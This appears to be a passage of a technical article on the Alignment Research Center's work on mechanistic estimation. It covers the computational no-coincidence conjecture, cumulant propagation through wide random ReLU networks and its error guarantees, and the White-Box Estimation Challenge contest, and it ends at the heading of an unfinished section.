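The no-coincidence principle also differs from ordinary induction. If 11 per cent of the first million digits of π were 3s, induction would predict the same proportion in the next million. The principle implies only that the excess has a cause, and nobody can tell whether the excess will continue until someone finds that cause.

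### A conjecture about reversible circuits

Gowers's principle is too informal to prove or refute, so ARC looked for a precise statement of a similar idea. It chose one about reversible circuits, which transform a string of bits so that different inputs always give different outputs.

Let C be a reversible circuit on 3n bits, and let P be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C scrambled its inputs at random, each of their outputs would have a chance of about 1 in 2ⁿ of ending in n zeros. We would then expect about 2ⁿ such outputs, and the chance of getting none would be roughly e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 20, this is one in a number with about 455,000 digits.

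Some circuits do have the property. A circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and its simple design is the reason that P holds. ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some such reason, and that a computer can check it efficiently. More exactly, there is a verification algorithm V that takes a circuit C and advice π, runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the circuit's size), and meets two conditions:

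- If C has property P, then V accepts C with some advice of polynomial length.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, V accepts no advice at all.

The second condition allows V to make some errors. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Whether an output ends in n zeros then depends only on the scrambled bits. There are 2ⁿ settings of these that end in n zeros, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of being scrambled into one that also does. The expected number of such settings is 1, so P holds with a probability of about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V can accept every circuit of this kind, even though most of them lack the property, because they are a tiny fraction of all random circuits.

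If the 99 per cent were 100, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, this would mean that if solutions to a kind of puzzle are easy to check, every puzzle of that kind with no solution has a short, checkable proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think NP = coNP is false. It is less clear how much weaker the 99 per cent version is. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that, under one further plausible assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

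ARC tried simpler settings first. One candidate for the coincidence was a circuit that outputs 1 on every input. This is unsurprising because many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant. V could also catch most exceptions without advice, by trying a few random inputs. Another candidate was a random graph with far more triangles than expected. That version of the conjecture is true, but ARC considers the reason uninteresting because graphs are too simple a setting.

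A reader commenting online on *A computational no-coincidence principle* objected that most true statements about simple programs have no explanation shorter than "we checked". The reader argued that accepting heuristic arguments as well as proofs would not help, because any system of arguments leaves some truths that it cannot establish.

ARC replies by counting the opportunities for luck. If there are about a thousand statements of a given length, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, then about ten will be true for no particular reason. ARC chose P to be so unlikely that luck should not produce a single example. For n = 20, its suggested design has 400 layers of 20 gates each. The number of such circuits has at most about 70,000 digits, while the odds against any one of them satisfying P by luck have about 455,000. But the calculation treats each circuit as a separate random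 draw, which is itself a presumption of independence. It shows why ARC finds the conjecture plausible, but it gives no new reason to accept the conjecture to someone who doubts that style of reasoning.

ARC also generated small reversible circuits with property P, and found an obvious structural reason for the property in them. This is weak evidence about large circuits, which can have much more complicated structure. ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. If it is false for reasons beyond its exact wording, ARC might lose confidence that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction.

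Even a proof of the conjecture would not establish the matching sampling principle, because V outputs only yes or no, and its advice need not describe a circuit's structure in any natural way. The conjecture does have the advantage that all its terms are defined.

### Wide random networks as a baseline

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for a kind of network that could replace them. Judging whether a network's behaviour is a coincidence requires knowing what networks do by chance. Random reversible circuits have a simple baseline because their outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson asked when the outputs of wide networks with random weights are also nearly independent, averaging over the weights with the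 inputs held fixed.

The answer depends on the activation function φ. Suppose that, over random draws of the weights, a neuron's values before activation on two different inputs have correlation k. In a very wide network, the correlation one layer later is

C(k) = E[φ(z₁)φ(z₂)] / E[φ(z₁)²],

where z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussians with correlation k. When k is 0, this equals E[φ(z₁)]² / E[φ(z₁)²], which is zero only if the average of φ is zero. For ReLU it is 1/π, or about 0.32, so even unrelated inputs become correlated after one layer. Further layers increase the correlation towards 1.

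Subtracting ReLU's average, 1/√(2π), from its output makes correlations fall with depth instead of rise. Two layers of ordinary ReLU raise a correlation of 0.5 to 0.61 and then 0.68, while two layers of the shifted version lower it to 0.43 and then 0.36. The S-shaped function tanh already has an average of zero. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that correlations between outputs shrink exponentially with depth exactly when φ is nonlinear and has an average of zero. Their result relies on an approximation from physics that drops small corrections for finite width.

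They then proposed a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The unlikely property is that no input made up of +1s and −1s gives an output whose n entries are all negative. As written, this property doesn't seem unlikely enough. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, so the expected number is 1. If the outputs were independent, about 37 per cent of networks would have no such input. V would have to accept all of those networks, but it also has to reject 99 per cent of random networks. Looking at only half of the output entries would fix the problem, since about 2^(n/2) inputs should then give all-negative results.

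The two settings also differ in how strongly outputs depend on one another. The dependence is exponentially small in random reversible circuits, but Dunbar and Aaronson's result gives only polynomially small dependence in networks. Closing this gap might require exponentially wide networks. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version is true.

### Better samplers

Beating simple Monte Carlo sampling is a weak test of an estimation method when a better sampler exists. Importance sampling, for instance, draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the event of interest is more common, and weights each draw to correct for the change. The probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds 4 is about 3 in 100,000. Estimating it by drawing from a Gaussian centred on 4 and reweighting takes about 7,000 times fewer draws than simple sampling for the same accuracy.

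ARC believes that mechanistic estimators can match every sampler, however sophisticated. Better samplers do well because they exploit some structure in the problem, and a mechanistic estimator can exploit the same structure. ARC also has a more formal argument, which treats the sampler itself as a new architecture M′. M′ takes the sampler's random numbers as input and outputs the sampler's estimate. If the sampler is unbiased, the average output of M′ is μ, the quantity being estimated. Applying the principle to M′ with ε = 1 then implies that some mechanistic estimator runs in about the same time as the sampler, with a squared error no larger than the sampler's variance.

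The same trick nearly removes ε from the principle. Let M′ run the original network on m random inputs and average the results. This divides the variance by m and multiplies the running time by m, so matching M′ at ε = 1 is the same as matching the original network at ε² = 1/m.

ARC concedes that neither argument is quite complete. The principle allows a different estimator for each architecture, so the estimator could change with every sampler and every m, but we want one that works for all of them. The requirement that the sampler be unbiased matters less, because with a biased sampler the same reasoning still gives a squared error of at most twice the sampler's own squared error, including the part due to bias.

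The reply therefore shows that the principle, if true, covers much more than simple sampling. But the reply assumes the principle, so it is not evidence that mechanistic methods can beat good samplers, and the experiments so far are mixed. On random MLPs, Wu and colleagues also tested quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws. It beat simple sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, much less than their own method did. By contrast, Hilton reported that on small trained language models with one to four layers, methods that used the models' internals beat simple sampling but lost to importance sampling.

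### Advice that nobody can check

The principle does not require the estimator to check its advice, even though a selective list of true facts can mislead a heuristic estimator and false advice could mislead it more. ARC argues that the "train and explain" version already guarantees accuracy on average over training runs, whether or not the estimator can check anything, and that some useful facts are impossible to check without a lot of computation.

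For example, a training algorithm might try a huge number of random functions and keep the one whose average output is furthest from one half. An explaining algorithm with access to the search could identify the result as an extreme case. But the finished function contains no pattern that shows this, so the explaining algorithm can only assert it, and the estimator has to accept the claim without checking it.

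Selection of this kind can have a large effect. If θ has a million bits and each setting gives an unrelated random function, the most extreme average will be about 1,200 standard deviations from one half. ARC considered a version in which the estimator does have to verify its advice. To make up for such selection, this version lets the estimator run longer by a factor of |θ|, the length of the weights. For a million weights, that is a million times as long as sampling takes, which ARC doesn't expect to be practical.

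ARC's first reply is sound for a developer who runs both algorithms, provided the explaining algorithm works as intended. It is much weaker for a regulator or customer who receives a finished model with the advice attached, because they would have to trust whoever trained the model or repeat the training.

### One estimator for every program

The principle covers every architecture, including a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. In that case, θ is a program that takes the inputs c and x and has to stop after a million steps. The Alignment Research Center points out that an estimator for this case would also work for all the others, because any network M_θ can be rewritten as a program only a fixed amount longer than θ. The principle therefore implies that a single algorithm, given good advice, can match sampling on anything a computer can do within a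 million steps.

There is also a version without advice, which ARC calls "arguably bold". In this version, θ is empty and the program itself is the random context c. The estimator has to match sampling on average over random programs. Since every program has some chance of being drawn, the error on each one has to shrink towards zero as the budget grows, though it can shrink slowly for rare programs. ARC expects that such an estimator would have to search systematically for structure, because it has no advice about where to look.

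Wu and colleagues describe their own conjecture with the same word, and illustrate it with chess. Suppose two neural networks play chess, and we want to know how often one beats the other. Playing 10,000 games would give the win rate to within about half a percentage point. If the conjecture is right, we could estimate the rate equally well without playing any games, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies. They regard their algorithms for random networks as a first glimpse of how this might work.

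Random networks, however, contain no strategies to reason about. Winer wrote in the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview that ARC had no non-trivial example it fully understood of a problem where an estimator has to identify and use learned structure. He added that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

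## Cumulant propagation through wide random networks

The average output of a network with random weights depends on every weight, and with two or more hidden layers the integral for this average usually can't be computed exactly. Wu and colleagues published an algorithm in May 2026 that estimates the average without running the network on any inputs. It is a form of cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues outlined in 2022 for circuits that add and multiply numbers. The algorithm starts with a description of the input distribution and updates it layer by layer to produce a description of the output.

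The network has n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each, so n is its width. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n. This is a standard initialization for ReLU networks because it keeps the typical size of the signal steady from layer to layer. The inputs are n independent standard Gaussians. A neuron's value before the activation function is its pre-activation, and its value afterwards is its activation.

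### Cumulants

Means and covariances describe a Gaussian distribution completely. Cumulants extend this description to other distributions. The first-order cumulant κ(X) is the mean of X, and the second-order cumulant κ(X, Y) is the covariance of X and Y, or the variance of X when Y = X. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

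The partition formula defines every order at once. It equates the average of a product with a sum over all the ways to split the factors into groups, where each split contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. For two and three variables this gives

E[XY] = κ(X, Y) + κ(X)κ(Y),

E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z).

Each line introduces one new cumulant, which we can find by subtracting the other terms. For example, let X be the output of a ReLU whose input is a standard Gaussian. The averages of X, X² and X³ are 0.3989, 0.5 and 0.7979. Setting all three variables in the second line equal to X gives a third cumulant of 0.7979 − 0.5984 + 0.1270 = 0.3265. This cumulant is positive because the distribution has a long tail on the right and none on the left.

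The cumulants of the network's input are known exactly. The means are 0, the variances are 1, and all other cumulants are 0.

### The matrix step and the activation step

Each layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and then applies the activation function φ. The matrix step is easy because cumulants are multilinear, which means that sums and constant factors can move outside them. If Z = WX, then

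κ(Z_i, Z_j) = Σ W_ia W_jb κ(X_a, X_b),

where the sum runs over all a and b. A third-order cumulant works the same way, with three copies of W. This step introduces no new error, but it is expensive. There are nᵏ cumulants of order k, and multiplying in the copies of W one at a time takes about nᵏ⁺¹ operations. At a width of 256, that is about 4 billion for the third order and a trillion for the fourth.

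The activation step is harder because φ is not linear. The algorithm first fits a Gaussian to each neuron's pre-activation, with the estimated mean μ and standard deviation σ. It then writes φ as a Hermite expansion, a sum of polynomials that are orthogonal under that Gaussian:

φ(z) = Σ (1/k!) c_k σᵏ He_k((z − μ)/σ), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

The first Hermite polynomials are He₀(z) = 1, He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1 and He₃(z) = z³ − 3z. The coefficient c_k is the average of φ(Y)He_k((Y − μ)/σ), divided by σᵏ, where Y has the fitted Gaussian distribution. For a smooth φ, this equals the average of φ's k-th derivative. For ReLU and a standard Gaussian, the coefficients from c₀ to c₄ are 0.399, 0.5, 0.399, 0 and −0.399. Stopping the series at degree n gives the best degree-n polynomial approximation to φ, in mean squared error under the fitted Gaussian.

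If two pre-activations Z_i and Z_j are jointly Gaussian, the covariance of their activations is

Cov[φ(Z_i), φ(Z_j)] = Σ (1/k!) c_k(i) c_k(j) Cov[Z_i, Z_j]ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

If two ReLU neurons have standard Gaussian pre-activations with correlation ρ, the covariance of their outputs is ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …. In the first layer of a random network of width 256, the correlation between two neurons is typically about 1/16 in magnitude, so the second term is about 2 per cent as large as the first.

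When the pre-activations are not Gaussian, their higher cumulants add further terms, which Wu and colleagues organize with diagrams. Each diagram is a way of sorting some number of copies of each neuron into groups. Its term in the sum is the product of one cumulant per group and one Hermite coefficient per neuron. The sum includes only diagrams whose groups link all the neurons together. No group can consist of just one or two copies of a single neuron, because the Hermite coefficients already account for that neuron's mean and variance.

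The sum over diagrams is infinite unless φ is a polynomial, so the algorithm truncates it. The user picks a maximum order K, and the algorithm tracks cumulants up to that order (plus one extra number when K is odd), drops the smaller diagrams, and returns the output means. When K = 2, the activation step gives each neuron a new mean of E[φ(Y)] and a new variance of E[φ(Y)²] − E[φ(Y)]², and multiplies the covariance of two different neurons i and j by c₁(i)c₁(j). For ReLU, c₁ is the probability that the neuron's fitted Gaussian is positive, so two neurons that are each active half the time keep a quarter of their covariance.

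### Earlier moment propagation

Much of this predates ARC's work. In 1999 Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton derived formulas for the mean and variance of the output when a Gaussian value passes through ReLU or one of several similar functions. Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, built network layers that pass on a mean and a variance for each neuron instead of a single value. They treated the inputs as independent Gaussians, ignoring covariances. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, included the covariances and gave the covariance formula above.

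Some researchers wanted to know how uncertainty about an input, from noise or deliberate tampering, affects a network's output. Fischer, René and colleagues (2022), who came from physics and neuroscience, wanted to understand how trained networks process information. Their paper, *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, describes each nonlinear layer as moving information between cumulants of different orders, and explains how to propagate cumulants with Hermite expansions. They also trained small networks on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits, using the cumulants of each class of image, but in practice they used only means and covariances.

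Wu and colleagues extended the method to any order K and proved how its error shrinks with width. They also compared it with sampling that used the same amount of computation. They showed that adding higher orders works only with two corrections. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the overall algorithm is not new, and says ARC found the corrections only after it set out to beat random sampling.

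### Two neurons and a second ReLU

A network with two inputs shows why the higher orders are useful. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard Gaussians. The first layer computes a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and a neuron in the second layer computes ReLU(a − b), whose average we want.

The pre-activations x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each have variance 2, and their covariance is 1 − 1 = 0. The ReLU outputs a and b each have variance 1 − 1/π, or about 0.682. They have the same mean and are independent, so a − b has mean 0, variance of about 1.363 and standard deviation of about 1.168. If a − b were Gaussian, the average of its positive part would be 1.168/√(2π), or about 0.466.

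The exact answer comes from pairing each x₁ with −x₁. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t for any number t, the two values of a − b in each pair add up to (x₁ + x₂) + (x₂ − x₁) = 2x₂, so their average is x₂. Also, a − b never has the opposite sign to x₂, so the second ReLU leaves both values unchanged when x₂ is positive and makes both 0 when x₂ is negative. The average over each pair is therefore ReLU(x₂), whose mean is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.

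The Gaussian estimate is about 17 per cent too high. The means, variances and covariances that went into it were all exact, so the whole error comes from the shape of the distribution. A quarter of the time x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both negative and a − b is exactly 0, which never happens with a Gaussian. Higher cumulants carry some of this information. For a single neuron, the sum over diagrams gives

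E[φ(Z)] = c₀ + c₃κ₃/3! + c₄κ₄/4! + …,

where κ₃ and κ₄ are the neuron's own third and fourth cumulants. By multilinearity, the third cumulant of a − b is the third cumulant of a minus that of b, which is 0. The fourth cumulants add up, to 2.24. The coefficient c₄ is −0.251 here, so the correction is −0.023. It lowers the estimate to 0.442 and closes about a third of the gap.

As with two ReLUs in a row, the error shrinks when a neuron adds up many small contributions. With two inputs, the fourth-order correction was 5 per cent of the estimate. If a neuron adds 128 independent ReLU outputs and subtracts 128 others, the correction is only 0.04 per cent of the estimate.

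But a wide layer does not guarantee this. If one neuron in a layer of 256 depends only on a and b, the estimate for it is still 17 per cent too high. Random weights almost never produce such a neuron, because they spread each neuron's input over the whole previous layer. Training can produce one wherever it lowers the loss. For this kind of reason, the Alignment Research Center expects the method to need changes for trained networks, where particular higher-order cumulants can become much more important.

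### Which cumulants the algorithm can drop

To choose what to track, Wu and colleagues worked out how large each cumulant typically is in a random network. Their bounds, which they proved for polynomial activation functions, give these sizes for the pre-activations, leaving out constant factors:

| Cumulant | Typical size | At width 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or variance of one neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of two neurons | 1/√n | 0.06 |
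| Third order | 1/n | 0.004 |
| Fourth order, with neurons in pairs, such as κ(Z_i, Z_i, Z_j, Z_j) | 1/n | 0.004 |
| Fourth order, otherwise | 1/n^1.5 | 0.0002 |

The aim is a mean squared error of about 1/nᴷ, so the algorithm can drop any cumulant whose squared size is no larger than that. For K = 2, it can drop everything from the third order up. For K = 3, it has to keep the third order and also account for fourth-order cumulants with neurons in pairs, because their squared size is 1/n². For every odd K, some cumulants of order K + 1 are likewise too large to ignore.

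One of the two corrections deals with this by also tracking a single number when K is odd, the full trace of the cumulant of order K + 1. For K = 3, this is the sum of κ(X_i, X_i, X_j, X_j) over all i and j, and for K = 1, the sum of all the variances. One number is enough because the next weight matrix mixes the whole layer, so to a first approximation only the average matters. With K = 1, for example, the algorithm estimates the variance of Z_i as the average variance in the previous layer times the sum of the squares of neuron i's weights.

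The other correction concerns cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. The covariance series works well for two different neurons because each further power of their covariance is smaller by a factor of about √n. For a neuron paired with itself, the covariance is the variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider, so neither does the error from cutting off the series. For a ReLU applied to a standard Gaussian, the first term gives a variance of 0.25, but the true value is 0.341.

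Wu and colleagues avoid this by expanding powers of φ as well as φ itself. The variance of an activation is E[φ²] − E[φ]², and for ReLU both of these averages under a Gaussian have exact formulas. Mixed cumulants reduce in a similar way. For instance,

κ(X_i, X_i, X_j) = κ(X_i², X_j) − 2κ(X_i)κ(X_i, X_j).

Each two-variable cumulant on the right now involves two different neurons, so its series shrinks as width grows and the algorithm can safely truncate it. Cumulants of this form, such as κ(X_i², X_j), are called power cumulants.

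They then tested the algorithm without either correction. In networks with four hidden layers, the full algorithm's error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ once the network was wide, while the simplified version's error levelled off as width increased. At K = 1, this happens because the simplified version assumes that every pre-activation has variance 1. The variance in the first layer is actually about 2, so the simplified version estimates the average ReLU output as 0.40 instead of 0.56, whatever the width. At width 256, the simplified version could not compete with sampling at any order.

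### Two variants of the algorithm

Most of the basic algorithm's computation is in the matrix step at the highest order, which takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations per layer. Wu and colleagues offer two modifications and also combine them.

The augmented version keeps more information with little extra computation. At K = 3, the basic version keeps only one number from the fourth-order cumulants, while the augmented version keeps an n × n table of everything that can be recovered by summing over pairs of matching indices. It discards only the "traceless" remainder, for which all such sums are zero. Carrying the table through a layer takes about n³ operations, while the third-order cumulants already take n⁴. In the researchers' operation counts for ReLU networks, the leading term stays at (7/3)n⁴L, and the next term rises from 252n³L to 260n³L.

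The factorized version computes the same answer as the basic one with fewer operations when K is at least 3. At K = 3, it never writes out the n³ third-order cumulants. It stores them as three matrices A, B and C with n rows and J columns, such that

κ(X_i, X_j, X_k) = Σ A_ir B_jr C_kr, for r from 1 to J,

averaged over the orderings of i, j and k. To apply the weight matrix, the algorithm replaces A, B and C with WA, WB and WC. This takes about n²J operations, which is an improvement on n⁴ as long as J stays well below n².

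J stays small because of how the third-order cumulants arise. They are zero at the input, and each activation step creates new ones, mainly from chains in which neuron i covaries with neuron j and neuron j covaries with neuron k. The product of these two covariances is already close to the required form. Including adjustments for repeated neurons, each layer adds 6n columns, so there are 6nℓ columns after ℓ layers.

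Because the number of columns grows, the compute required increases with the square of the depth. The leading term is 30n³L², compared with (7/3)n⁴L for the basic version. With n = 256 neurons per layer and L = 4 hidden layers, removing a factor of n would by itself reduce compute by a factor of 256, but the larger constant and the extra factor of L bring the reduction down to a factor of about 5. The reduction grows with width and disappears in networks that are deep enough relative to their width.

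### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions and random Gaussian weights. Both concern a target ε² for the mean squared error, averaged over random draws of the weights. The target may shrink as the width n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

According to the first theorem, the basic algorithm achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε². This matches Monte Carlo sampling, which needs 1/ε² forward passes of about n² operations each.

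By the second theorem, if ε² is also of order 1/n² or smaller, the factorized algorithm achieves the same error in time of order n/ε², which is a factor of n faster than sampling. The extra condition is needed because looser targets require a K of 1 or 2, where factorizing saves no time. Roughly, the theorem covers targets for which sampling would need at least n² forward passes, or about 65,000 at width 256.

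These are worst-case figures, because K has to be a whole number. The algorithm uses the smallest K for which 1/nᴷ is no larger than ε². When ε² is exactly 1/nᴷ, it does better than the theorems promise, and when the target is slightly tighter, it has to pay for a whole extra order. The running times, again without constants, are:

| Target ε² | Sampling | Basic | Factorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n³ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n³ |
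| 1/n^3.01 | n^5.01 | n⁵ | n⁴ |
| 1/n^3.5 | n^5.5 | n⁵ | n⁴ |
| 1/n⁴ | n⁶ | n⁵ | n⁴ |

At best, the factorized version is therefore n² times faster than sampling, and the basic version is n times faster.

The proofs work layer by layer, bounding first the true cumulants and then the errors in the estimated ones. The main tool is averaging over the next weight matrix. Since the weights are independent with mean zero, a product of weights averages to zero unless each weight appears an even number of times, which removes most of the terms. For example, the covariance of two first-layer neurons is a sum of n products of different weights. Its average over random weights is zero, and its average square is n × (2/n)² = 4/n, so its typical size is 2/√n, which gives the 1/√n in the table of sizes.

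Training makes the weights dependent, so this argument fails for trained networks. Even for random networks, the theorems guarantee good estimates only on average over many networks, and the estimate for an individual network can be worse. The guarantees hold in the limit of infinite width, so they don't cover a width of 256 neurons. The constants they omit also depend on the depth.

ReLU is not a polynomial either, so the proofs do not cover the networks in the main experiments. Wu and colleagues believe they can extend both theorems to general activation functions with more work. This is difficult because they do not expect the infinite sum over diagrams to converge at any fixed width for a function like ReLU. They do expect a fixed cut-off to become more accurate as the width grows, as happens with similar series in statistics. ReLU causes a further problem because some of its Hermite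 coefficients grow without bound as a neuron's variance approaches zero. A proof would have to show that such neurons are rare enough to be harmless.

### Measured gains over sampling

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. Wu and colleagues ran all four versions of the algorithm (basic, augmented, factorized, and both combined) with K from 1 to 4. They averaged the squared error over all output neurons and five random networks of each kind. The reference values came from 2³⁴ samples per network and have a sampling error of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ in variance-normalized units, so the test cannot measure errors smaller than that.

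With a single hidden layer, the pre-activations are exactly Gaussian, so the algorithm gives the exact answer. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations, so the typical error was about 30 times smaller. With four hidden layers, the gain was between 10 and 100 times for most settings, and the best versions beat sampling across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling at K = 4.

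The quasi-Monte Carlo baseline, which used Sobol sequences, improved on simple sampling by a factor of about 10 at most.

The algorithm did poorly on narrow networks, especially deep ones, and raising K sometimes made the estimate worse. This fits the theory, because the method relies on each higher order being smaller than the last. In a narrow network the higher orders are not small, so including only some of them can increase the error.

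The results were similar for tanh and for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The tanh networks needed random bias terms, constants added to the pre-activations, because otherwise every average output would be zero by symmetry. Neither function has simple formulas for its Hermite coefficients, so the researchers calculated them numerically, as weighted sums of the function's values at 100 fixed points. They concede that this step is arguably not mechanistic, because it infers an average from a set of evaluated cases. But it evaluates only a known function of one variable and does not run the network on any input.

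The comparisons depend on how operations are counted. A third-order cumulant has the same value for any ordering of its three neurons, so most entries in a full table of cumulants are repeats. The researchers' code calculates these repeats, but their operation counts exclude them on the grounds that better software could skip them. For the basic version at K = 4, this lowers the count for the matrix step by about five-sixths.

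The algorithm still beat sampling in running time on Nvidia B200 processors for networks with two hidden layers. For deeper networks, its relative performance was generally worse than the operation counts suggest, and the Alignment Research Center says it often lost to sampling. A small share of the algorithm's operations, which the code handles inefficiently in plain Python, took up most of its running time. Sampling consists almost entirely of large matrix multiplications, which existing hardware and software already do very fast. Wu and colleagues expect that better code would bring the timings close to what the operation counts suggest, especially for wide networks, but they have not written it.

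## Deeper networks and the public estimation contest

Cumulant propagation loses accuracy as networks get deeper. The approximations at each layer add a small error to the description of the activations, and these errors accumulate from layer to layer. The theorems for wide random networks avoid this problem by fixing the number of layers. In 2026 ARC opened a public prize contest on the problem of deeper networks.

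### How the error grows with depth

For L hidden layers of n neurons, Wu and colleagues conjecture a variance-normalized mean squared error of at most c_K(L/n)ᴷ. As before, K is the highest order of cumulant tracked, and the constant c_K depends only on K. They have not proved this, because the effect of depth is hard to analyse precisely. At width 256, (L/n)ᴷ takes these values:

| Hidden layers | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
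|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 4 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 8 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 32 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

Going from 2 layers to 8 multiplies the K = 2 value by 16 and the K = 4 value by 256. A higher K still looks better at every depth in the table, but the table leaves out c_K, which probably grows fast. If c_K grew no faster than exponentially, raising K would drive the error to zero in any network that was wide enough for its depth. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' expectation that the underlying series diverges for ReLU at any fixed width.

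The factorized algorithm's compute also grows with the square of the depth, while a forward pass's compute grows only in proportion to it. Doubling the depth therefore doubles the number of forward passes that could be run with the same compute. If the real error follows the conjectured bound, doubling the depth also multiplies the error by eight at K = 3, so the advantage over sampling shrinks by a factor of 16, or 32 at K = 4. This fits the experiments at width 256, where the K = 4 version was the first to fall behind sampling, at eight layers. Doubling the width restores only a factor of 4 in either case.

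Two cases remain open even for random weights. If depth grows in proportion to width, L/n does not shrink, so widening the network no longer helps. If the width stays fixed while the target error shrinks towards zero, sampling eventually reaches the target, but a diverging series does not. Some other mechanistic method might match sampling in these cases, but nobody has found one.

### The rules of the contest

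ARC runs the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. In its announcement, ARC said it was very confident that entrants could significantly improve its methods, and that it strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling altogether. The rules allow any method, including sampling.

An entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and returns each neuron's average activation over standard Gaussian inputs. Only the last layer counts towards the score. AIcrowd compares the answers with averages from a very large number of sampled inputs, roughly a billion per network. The network's shape has changed with each round, as set out in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026):

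| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Layers divided by width | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Budget (arithmetic operations) | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Prizes | none | $50,000 | $100,000 |

In every round, the budget allows about 65,000 forward passes. The best score in Phase 2 earns $50,000, and a separate $20,000 prize goes to the entry whose ideas most advance ARC's research.

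AIcrowd's *scoring model* defines the score as the mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the budget used, and lower is better. The multiplier can't go below one tenth, so an inaccurate program that uses very little compute gains little. Plain sampling gets about the same score whether it uses the whole budget or a tenth of it, because halving the number of samples doubles the error and halves the multiplier. Scores are not divided by the variance of the outputs, so the 1/N rule does not apply to them directly. In billionths, the unit used for scores below, plain sampling scored 647 in Phase 1.

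### Phase 1 favoured sampling

In the 8-layer warm-up, the best entries appear to have been variants of the factorized K = 3 algorithm, combined with small learned networks. In Phase 1, with 32 layers, the best methods instead tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd. AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on fresh networks when Phase 2 opened, and prizes depend on those results. The scores here come from the public leaderboard, which used 50 networks, and the descriptions of methods are the entrants' own claims.

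*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) contains much of the public information about the contest. Its author, a security engineer, finished 133rd of 311 entrants. The survey covers only methods that entrants chose to publish, and many high-scoring teams published nothing.

None of the published entries that avoided running the network beat plain sampling. In the simplest, *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation*, pscamillo (2026) found that covariance propagation overestimates the final averages by a nearly constant proportion. Multiplying the estimates by 0.992 cut the squared error to about a third. Another entrant later arrived at almost the same constant, but nobody has derived it. In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, Pepper (2026) trained a propagation rule on about half a million random networks. One learned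 component used 61 per cent of the program's compute, and removing it barely changed the predictions.

In *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks*, Cipo rebuilt the fourth-order cumulants at each layer from a few patterns in the covariances. According to jamesrahenry, this removed 77 per cent of the K = 3 algorithm's squared error at 32 layers. Cipo's tests also give some support to the conjectured effect of depth, since the error grew roughly as depth to the power 2.7 for K = 3 and 4.1 for K = 4, compared with predicted powers of 3 and 4. The best published score without sampling was 997, from *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32*, which describes a propagation method with corrections fitted to its behaviour across all the layers.

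### Hybrid estimators

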